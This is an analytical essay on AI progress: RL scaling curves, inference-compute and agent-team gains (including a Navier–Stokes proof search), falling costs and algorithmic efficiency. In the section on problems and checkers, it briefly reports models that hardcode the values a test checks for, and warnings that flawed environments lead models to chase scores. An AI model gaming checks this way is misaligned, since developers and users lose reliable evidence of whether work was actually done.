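The cleanest public comparison of models with and without heavy RL is between o3 and GPT-4o, whose base models had nearly the same loss. In Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o 127 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, a gap of 22 points. On the public version, Epoch AI gives o3 147.1 and GPT-4o 128.8, a gap of 18 points.

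The losses are almost equal, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain the gap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with "much of the gain", and the comparison doesn't support a much stronger claim. RL also taught o3 to reason at length, so the 22 points include the benefit of using more inference compute on each answer. OpenAI's methods and training problems changed as well. One commenter in the forum discussion *Fine-tune base model on synthetic long CoT problem solving examples* guessed that new automatic graders, covering more kinds of problem, explained a large part of the improvement from o1 to o3.

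o1 scored 142.5, so 15.5 of the 22 points came with the first full reasoning model. The step from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points and took more than ten times as much RL compute, according to Khatri and colleagues.

DeepSeek's models provide a second comparison, in which the base model is public. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's scale, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scores 139.7. RL for R1-Zero, an experimental model built on the same base, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. A gain of 6.6 points is large for a few per cent more compute, which explains why developers turned to RL so quickly.

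### A steeper trend since September 2024

The same change is visible across the field. Epoch AI separated non-reasoning models from reasoning models and fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the models that set a new record within each group. The line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models, from o1-mini onwards, rises by 14. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 2.3-fold a year for non-reasoning models and about sevenfold a year for reasoning models.

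The reasoning line is higher as well as steeper. It was already nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, and the gap grows to about 18 points by June 2026 if the non-reasoning line is extended that far. That extension is a guess, because the last model on the non-reasoning line came out in February 2025 and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives reasons not to credit the whole difference to RL. Heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects can't be separated in the trend. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as two straight lines. Three of the study's four measures accelerated, and all three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. The fourth, an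 index based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change.

The timing is also slightly off, because Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. RL may have begun earlier than the reasoning models did. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected RL even then. A more sceptical forum commenter, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, warns that the ECI and METR's time horizon may share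 a measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would prove little. An artefact seems unlikely to account for a doubling of the slope, but the possibility is a good reason not to count the two measures as independent evidence.

### The S-shaped curve

Developers would like a scaling law for RL as good as the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues made the first large public attempt, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They found that the pass rate R on the held-back problems follows an S-shaped curve:

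R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the RL compute so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The next table uses invented values of 20% for R₀ and 60% for A. It sets B to 2, which is close to the values in the study.

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
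| --- | --- | --- |
| One third of C_mid | 10% | 24% |
| C_mid | 50% | 40% |
| 3 × C_mid | 90% | 56% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% | 59.6% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99.99% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes within a ninefold range of compute. Beyond that range, a developer who keeps training the same model on the same problems gains almost nothing by spending ten times as much.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The results closely followed the predicted curve. They did so again with a larger model, where the team fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. These predictions are good, but they extend to only two to three times the GPU-hours used for fitting. The runs are also small by commercial standards. At typical efficiency, 100,000 hours on the chips they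 used is at most a few times 10²³ operations, or 1 to 2% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

This ceiling applies to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe, and changing any of them can move it. Raising the numerical precision of the model's last layer lifted the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, although it mattered much less once the rest of the recipe had improved. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, first published in 2024 and since updated, says that researchers often confuse raising the ceiling with reaching it sooner. A recipe that looks better in a short test can have a lower ceiling and so do worse in a large run.

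The ceiling is also partly due to the measure, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. A model that has stopped improving on one set of problems may improve again on a harder set. Progress can therefore continue through a series of S-curves if someone keeps supplying new problems.

### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL scales very badly. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising with RL compute and with inference compute. Increasing inference compute roughly a hundredfold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On the charts' logarithmic compute axes, the RL line is about half as steep, so RL compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to take accuracy from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this,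 with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold.

RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as inference does for the same gain, so ten times the RL compute is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord combined this with outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Matching that gain with RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

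Tenfold increases in RL training were affordable only while RL was a small part of the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord thought developers were close to that point, and that one more tenfold increase might be the last cheap one. Progress would then have to come mainly from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of each use of the model.

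A rough check against Epoch AI's ECI scores suggests Ord was probably right that multiplying RL compute by ten improves a model less than multiplying pretraining compute by ten. On the ECI, o3 is 4.4 points above o1, and GPT-5 is 2.9 points above o3. If each step used ten times as much RL compute, as Ord supposed, a tenfold increase added 3 or 4 points. GPT-4.5, with perhaps ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, is 8.8 points above GPT-4o. That gain is two or three times as large, close to the factor of three that Ord's figures imply, though the scores are uncertain by a point or two and each step also included better methods.

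The exchange rate with inference is less certain. It comes mainly from the slopes of two charts for one series of models on one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. The slope also depends too heavily on the training recipe and the problems to be a law of RL. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, a ninefold increase in RL compute produced most of the possible gain, whereas Ord's line implies a rise in accuracy of about 15 percentage points. The rise was steeper in their runs partly because the test problems closely resembled the training problems.

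Large RL runs can be worthwhile even at Ord's exchange rate, where ten times the RL compute is equivalent to three times the tokens, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Ten times the RL compute adds nine times the present RL bill, and three times the tokens adds twice the present serving bill, so RL is cheaper whenever serving costs more than 4.5 times as much as the RL run. Anthropic spent up to $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, while a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If RL for its main model cost that much, ten times as much would add $1.3 billion, and tripling the tokens would add up to $4.8 billion in six months. This somewhat overstates the advantage of RL, since RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does and Anthropic serves several models. But RL can still be worthwhile when it costs as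 much as pretraining.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the other half of the argument, that the gains depend on ever more expensive answers. A reader of the article suggests testing this by checking whether the cost of completing METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks.

### Whether the burst is over

Ord's accounting leads to the broader claim that RL gave the field a single burst of progress. The LessWrong comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons to RL quickly catching up with pretraining in scale. It says that RL had already almost caught up in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. If the extra growth stops there, it will have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

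From o1 to GPT-5, in less than eight months, RL compute may have grown a hundredfold while the ECI score rose by 7.3 points, a rate of 11 points a year. Once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 3 or 4 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, more RL would then add only 2 or 3 points a year.

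No such slowdown had appeared by mid-2026. The ECI record rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model in Epoch AI's data beat that record over the next two months, but that is too short a gap to mean much. thezvi reports that METR's study of Anthropic also found no strong diminishing returns. The reasoning models' lead of 18 points over the extended non-reasoning line equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate. That is much more than the comment allowed for, although the comment was measuring against the trend in time horizons.

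RL compute may not have caught up with pretraining compute when the comment supposed. Developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested an equal split between the two in July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the stages after pretraining had begun to match and overtake it by 2026. The comparison also depends on hardware. GB200 racks help RL more than they help pretraining, so their arrival would have let developers scale RL further for the same money.

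The continued progress could also have come from sources other than more RL, such as OpenAI's renewed pretraining gains or AI's help with research. The burst argument may therefore be right that the cheap growth in RL compute is ending but wrong about what happens to capabilities, because other gains arrived as that growth ended.

### Problems and checkers

More RL compute is useful only with problems of the right difficulty. Khatri and colleagues discarded problems on which all 16 attempts got the same result, and permanently dropped any that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes improved results. They also show that RL runs out of useful problems as the model improves, because the existing ones become too easy to teach it anything. Someone then has to supply harder problems with reliable checks.

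Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that RL had conclusively reached expert performance only in competitive programming and mathematics. Both fields have what he called a clean signal, such as a known answer or a set of tests that a program must pass. Human ratings are a poorer signal, partly because people tend to prefer longer answers. Tests are imperfect too, and Douglas described models that find out which values a test checks for and write them directly into their code.

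More compute can make this worse because a model that makes more attempts has more chances to find a flaw in the checker. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that flawed training environments can directly cause models to chase scores or act on misaligned goals. So a developer can't solve the supply problem by generating large numbers of tasks with sloppy checkers.

Users are a possible new source of training problems. Dwarkesh Patel's *What I learned this week* describes how a company with a coding product could use its customers' work. A customer may go back and forth with the model more than ten times before getting the code they want. The company can then train a model to produce the final version on the first try, and penalise the kinds of drafts that customers rejected or edited. This would yield many realistic problems at little cost. The signal is weaker than a proof or a known answer,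 because customers sometimes accept code with mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Work that is hard to score

If RL improves only what a program can score, its gains may look larger on benchmarks than they are in most jobs, because benchmark tasks also have to be scored. Understanding AI describes a task from METR's tests that involves speeding up a tool for simulating trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, without losing any of the tool's functions. The task takes a human programmer about eight hours. It is demanding, but its goal is clear and a program can check both the speed and the functions, whereas few ordinary office assignments are so well specified.

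Khatri and colleagues saw a small version of this problem within mathematics. When they trained with small batches, the model kept improving on held-back problems from the training collection but stopped improving on outside benchmarks. Larger batches avoided this. Larger models, longer attempts and fewer cut-off answers also seemed to help the gains carry over to those benchmarks.

Evidence from work inside the AI companies is less encouraging. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks selecting for clear-cut tasks. The data don't isolate the effect of RL, and real work can fail for reasons that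 have little to do with training, such as missing context. Still, one would expect a widening gap between scored tasks and messy ones if RL's gains transferred only in part.

Some skills clearly do transfer. Breaking up a problem, checking intermediate results and trying another approach after a failure are useful in legal research as well as in algebra. Judging whether an essay is good is harder to learn through reinforcement learning. Douglas expected AI to contribute to Nobel-winning research before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in research can be checked in some way.

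### RL on a better base model

A better base model makes RL more productive, because RL can reinforce only what the model sometimes gets right. The next table shows the chance that 16 attempts at a problem include both successes and failures, which the model needs to learn from the problem.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts are useful |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
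| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% |

On hard problems, a small improvement in pretraining can make a large difference to how much reinforcement learning adds. On a 100-step task in which any error is fatal, a model that gets 95% of steps right succeeds at least once in only 9% of groups of 16 attempts. At 98% per step, that rises to 90%. The second model therefore has ten times as many chances to learn from the same problems, even if it learns no better from each chance.

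Experiments support the direction of this effect. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 groups of specialised parameters and uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It overtook the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. The larger model uses more compute per token, but the one-sixth figure already includes this because it measures compute rather than the number of attempts. The researchers didn't vary pretraining separately from model size and design, so the result can't show how much a given fall in loss helps.

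OpenAI's sequence of models also supports this view. GPT-4 could already reason in writing, which gave RL something to reinforce. In the year after o1, while the loss stayed nearly flat, the company's standard flagship gained 10.6 points on Epoch AI's scale, reaching 153.3 with GPT-5.2. Over the next seven months, as the loss fell, it gained another 7.8 points, or 13.5 a year. The difference between the two rates is within the uncertainty of the scores, and OpenAI changed much else in that time. But if better base models do raise the limit on what RL can achieve, a developer can repeat much of the earlier rapid gain each time pretraining improves, by running RL again on problems that the previous model almost never solved.

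## Gains from longer thinking, agent teams and better tools

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts gives a developer something to reinforce in training. But the model may already be good enough for a user who can pay for a few hundred attempts and recognise the right one. There are three main ways to get more from a finished model without changing its parameters:

- Let it reason for longer before it answers.
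- Let it make many attempts and pick the best.
- Run many copies as a team, with tools such as a programming environment and files for keeping notes.

Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and after a while the model tends to repeat the same ideas without making progress. Extra attempts help only to the extent that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Agents in a team can work in parallel only on independent parts of a job, and they have to keep one another informed.

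### Many attempts and a checker

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The next table applies this to a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts. In the third column, the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first accepted answer. In the last column, the user has no checker and picks an answer at random.

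| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers | No checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right only half the time, however many attempts the model makes. If the model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, an accepted answer would be right about 1% of the time. So on hard problems, the checker's false acceptance rate has to be well below the model's success rate.

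A user without a checker can do better than picking an answer at random by taking the model's most common answer. This works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote. But voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, and it is almost useless on a problem with a 1% success rate.

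The formula also assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on half the problems in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each problem would solve 99% of them. They would actually solve 50%, and a million attempts would solve no more.

### Measured gains from larger token budgets

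The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how much extra inference compute helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The budget covers everything a model reads and writes in one run. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its older parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they were told after each answer whether it was correct.

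The next table shows gains averaged over the six models. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
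| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but the budget was only 37% larger, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve of its problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to less than one and a half problems. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also differed widely from model to model.

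The institute had also run hacking exercises with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. If that pattern holds, longer reasoning will help more as models get better, and tests with small token budgets will increasingly understate what new models can do.

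Much of this depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when it was told whether each one was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't. Even the 9 points are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user with no answer key would have to choose among them. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

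Models also start repeating their answers before they run out of tokens. The software stopped a run when three answers in a row were essentially the same. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way, and nearly all the benefit of resubmitting came from the first three or four answers.

### One long run or ten short ones

The same total budget allows either one long run or ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of questions, while at least one of ten short runs was right on 61%. On HealthBench the figures were 50% and 78%, counting answers above a fixed score as right. On the other three benchmarks, where the model works step by step with tools, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points.

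These results also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. If each short run independently had even a 20% chance of solving each question of Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs would together solve 89% of the questions. The actual figure was 61%, which means that many questions were too hard to solve in any of the ten runs.

The newest models gained least from splitting a token budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. A short run may end before it makes progress on a problem that needs many steps. Averaged over all the models, ten runs did better than one on FrontierMath only when the total budget reached 9 or 10 million tokens.

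### The Navier–Stokes run

A team of agents can combine long runs with many attempts. The most striking example so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize, was whether solutions to the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that they can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at a point under a smooth external force.

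According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the problem for 88 hours. A hundred agents started with the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity, and found a blowup there after about 50 hours. That convinced OpenAI that the full problem was within reach. In total, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, about a tenth of the rental cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

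If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, the run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. A team can do a century of work in four days only if nearly all of it can be done in parallel. If a tenth of it had to be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents would have needed ten years. Mathematical search suits a team because agents can try many routes to a proof at once, and most of those routes can fail without holding up the rest.

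Communication is another constraint. An average agent wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour and one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. The agents evidently did most of their work alone. They had little choice, because if messages averaged 200 tokens, reading all of them would have meant 540 million tokens for each agent, about 40 times what it wrote. A team of this size needs some way to pass each result only to the agents that can use it. If the team discards a useful result or passes on a false one, adding agents may not help.

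OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Lean is close to the perfect checker in the table above, and it would have let OpenAI reject any number of flawed proofs with little effort.

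In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that translating the proof into Lean and checking it, using GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours after the first 88. So the agents presumably judged most partial results by ordinary mathematical reasoning during the main search. This is less reliable than checking in Lean, but it only had to be good enough to keep the search on course, because the Lean check would catch any remaining error at the end.

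The proof depended on more than inference compute. The search used an unreleased model, and OpenAI said that a "step change" in that model's performance was one reason for starting it. The technique of applying a smooth outside force came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI also started the search after hearing rumours that others had solved prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster, who was using the same technique on the Euler equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, says the rumours were about their work. OpenAI denies having seen that work before it became public, though it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even a vague hint about which approach works can save a search like this a great deal of computation.

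OpenAI tried its model on all the open prize problems and announced a solution to this one. A budget large enough for one famous problem may therefore be far too small for another, and nobody could have predicted the difference from a scaling curve. OpenAI could test how much team size mattered by running the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, without giving it the published proof.

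### What the software around a model adds

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute it would take to match the gains from improvements made after training, such as better prompts, tools and methods for choosing among answers. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and 60% when it can use a calculator. If the developer would have needed five times the training compute to reach 60% without the calculator, the calculator is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase, while usually costing less than 1% as much as the original training.

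The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, so these were big gains. But they overlap, so they can't be multiplied together, and they apply to the models of 2023. Some of the techniques have since been built into the models. Developers used to prompt models to reason step by step, but reinforcement learning now trains models to do it unasked. Adding the old prompt to a current model will therefore help much less than the 2023 estimate suggests.

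The AI Security Institute's 2026 results show that the same weights can produce very different scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a loop that lets a model resubmit answers raised scores by a factor of 1.4 without feedback and 2.0 with it. The loop takes a few lines of ordinary software, but its value depends on a source of feedback. Where no program can check the answers, the feedback would have to come from an expert, whose time may cost more than running the model.

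McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple agent program throughout, so they didn't measure what better software would add. They cite earlier work in which purpose-built programs substantially changed a model's scores, and they regard their results as a lower bound. I expect the remaining gain to be largest for long tasks with many tools, where poor notes or a badly timed summary can lose hours of work. It should be smallest for short questions where the model's reasoning time is already unlimited.

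### Falling prices

Almost no one can afford a result that costs $15 million, but the price of AI has been falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a graduate-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

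The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It uses the full cost of an answer, including all the tokens the model needs, so a wordy model doesn't look cheap just because its price per token is low. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, it falls by only 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

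Epoch AI also cautions that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that real users save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, in which prices fall each year by about threefold on one mathematics test, 24-fold on another, and 10- to 1,000-fold for tokens at a given level of performance. Prices are almost certainly falling, but the 13-fold figure is an average over a few kinds of question.

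If the price of the Navier–Stokes effort fell 13-fold a year, a comparable search would cost about $1.2 million after one year and $90,000 after two. At the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older scores, it would cost $3.2 million and then $680,000. Either rate would put such a search within the budget of a large research group. But a small model that matches o3 on exam questions may still be much worse at research, so the price of open-ended work could fall more slowly. A reader of the Epoch AI article argues that the full price of useful work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expects that price to fall much more slowly.

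Cheaper attempts can also let a fixed budget achieve more. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer, a budget for 100 attempts gives a 10% chance of success. If attempts by an equally able model become 13 times cheaper, the same budget pays for 1,300 attempts, and the chance rises to 73%. People can do more as a result, although the model is no more capable on any single attempt.

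Hardware limits how many people can run thousand-agent searches at once. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More efficient models let the same chips run more agents, but large numbers of these searches would still compete for chips with everything else customers want to run.

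There is little sign so far that progress depends on spending ever more per task. When Redwood Research excluded models that exceeded increasingly strict cost limits, capability still doubled about every three months. Redwood acknowledges that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make success look cheaper than it is.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

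All of the methods above make the most of a model's best attempts, but a company that wants to automate a routine job cares more about the worst ones. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

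The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one right answer in every family of question variants. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. The gap between best and most consistent performance was far larger for weaker models, reaching 80 points.

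The models succeed at least once in every family, but one success is weak evidence that the ability is there and only needs bringing out. A model that can only narrow the number of mugs down to three, four or five, and then guesses, has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

The fall from about 97% to 86% doesn't settle the question either. Consider a simplified version of the test, with one try at each of the four variants, and two imaginary models:

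- The first has a 97% chance on every question and makes its errors at random. It gets all four variants right in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families.
- The second always fails one particular variant in 12% of families and never makes any other error. It also averages 97%, and it gets all four right in 88% of families.

The two models would be hard to tell apart by their scores, but only the first has unused ability. If it answered each question three times and took the majority answer, it would be right 99.7% of the time and get all four variants right in 99% of families. The second model would make the same mistakes in every vote, so only a better model or a suitable tool would help.

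Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and on those questions extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture will usually reason from the same misreading, however long it thinks. So most of the gap looks like missing ability, but a good part of the errors on text probably comes from ability the models use inconsistently. The test allowed no outside tools, though, and a program that enlarges part of a picture might fix some of the visual errors without changing the model.

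Some inconsistency goes away as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that, among tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, newer models succeeded more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. Reinforcement learning should have this effect, so if today's model solves a task in one run out of five and the result can be checked dependably, the next model may well solve it nearly every time. There is less reason to expect this improvement on a picture that the model misreads in every run.

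## How much of the progress comes from scale and how much from research

New models beat old ones partly because developers train them with more compute, and partly because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain since a reference date. Anything that saves training compute counts towards the gain, including better network designs, better training procedures and better-chosen text. This gain is usually called algorithmic progress, although the part that comes from data has little to do with algorithms.

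To estimate the gain, researchers fix a level of performance and work out how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Models from different developers almost never reach exactly the same level, so researchers also have to estimate how much extra compute improves performance.

### Sixfold a year, with a wide margin

Ho and colleagues get that figure from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, they assume

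ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is what compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability. On Epoch AI's public index that is about 9 points, close to the 8.8 by which GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o.

b is the part of ability that compute doesn't explain. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

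OpenAI's models illustrate the method and one of its weaknesses. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so probably no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, which explains at most 0.39 of the 1.05-unit difference. The remaining 0.66 units correspond to an efficiency gain of about 50-fold in 29 months, or fivefold a year. The same calculation for GPT-4.5, which has an ability of 2.09, leaves only 0.10 units, less than a twofold efficiency gain in almost two years. Something may have gone wrong with GPT-4.5's training run, but GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, unlike GPT-4.5. The method counts the benefit of reasoning as a saving in training compute, even though reasoning uses extra compute for every answer.

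The estimate also depends heavily on which Llama generation k is taken from. The last column below shows the yearly rise in b divided by 0.55 units, the total yearly progress of the leading models.

| Models used to estimate k | Ability added by tenfold compute | Yearly efficiency gain (95% range) | Share of progress from efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 55% |
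| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 73% |

If added compute produces little progress, efficiency must explain more of it, which is why the estimate based on LLaMA 3.1 is so high. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that estimate but had no strong reason to leave it out. On their central estimate, efficiency accounts for 54% of the progress. The remaining 46% corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, in line with other estimates.

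Researchers also disagree about which later models to count. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because the compute of the final training run understates the total compute behind them. With those models excluded, the sixfold figure tracks the models that led the field in ability. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date instead, including some that never led but got unusually much out of their compute, gives a gain of about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The sixfold figure therefore measures how fast the leaders' methods improved, while the ninefold figure measures how fast the best methods anywhere did.

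### Recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

None of this shows where the savings come from, but Patel and Han measured that directly for small models in their experiment with recipes and datasets from different years. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was from OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent datasets such as UltraFineWeb contain pages that a trained classifier picked out as useful from scrapes of the whole web.

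Patel and Han found a 12.0-fold saving from data and a 3.7-fold saving from models, which they describe as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because efficiency gains multiply, logarithms give a fairer comparison, and they attribute about two thirds of the gain to data and one third to models. The two effects were also mostly independent. Adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

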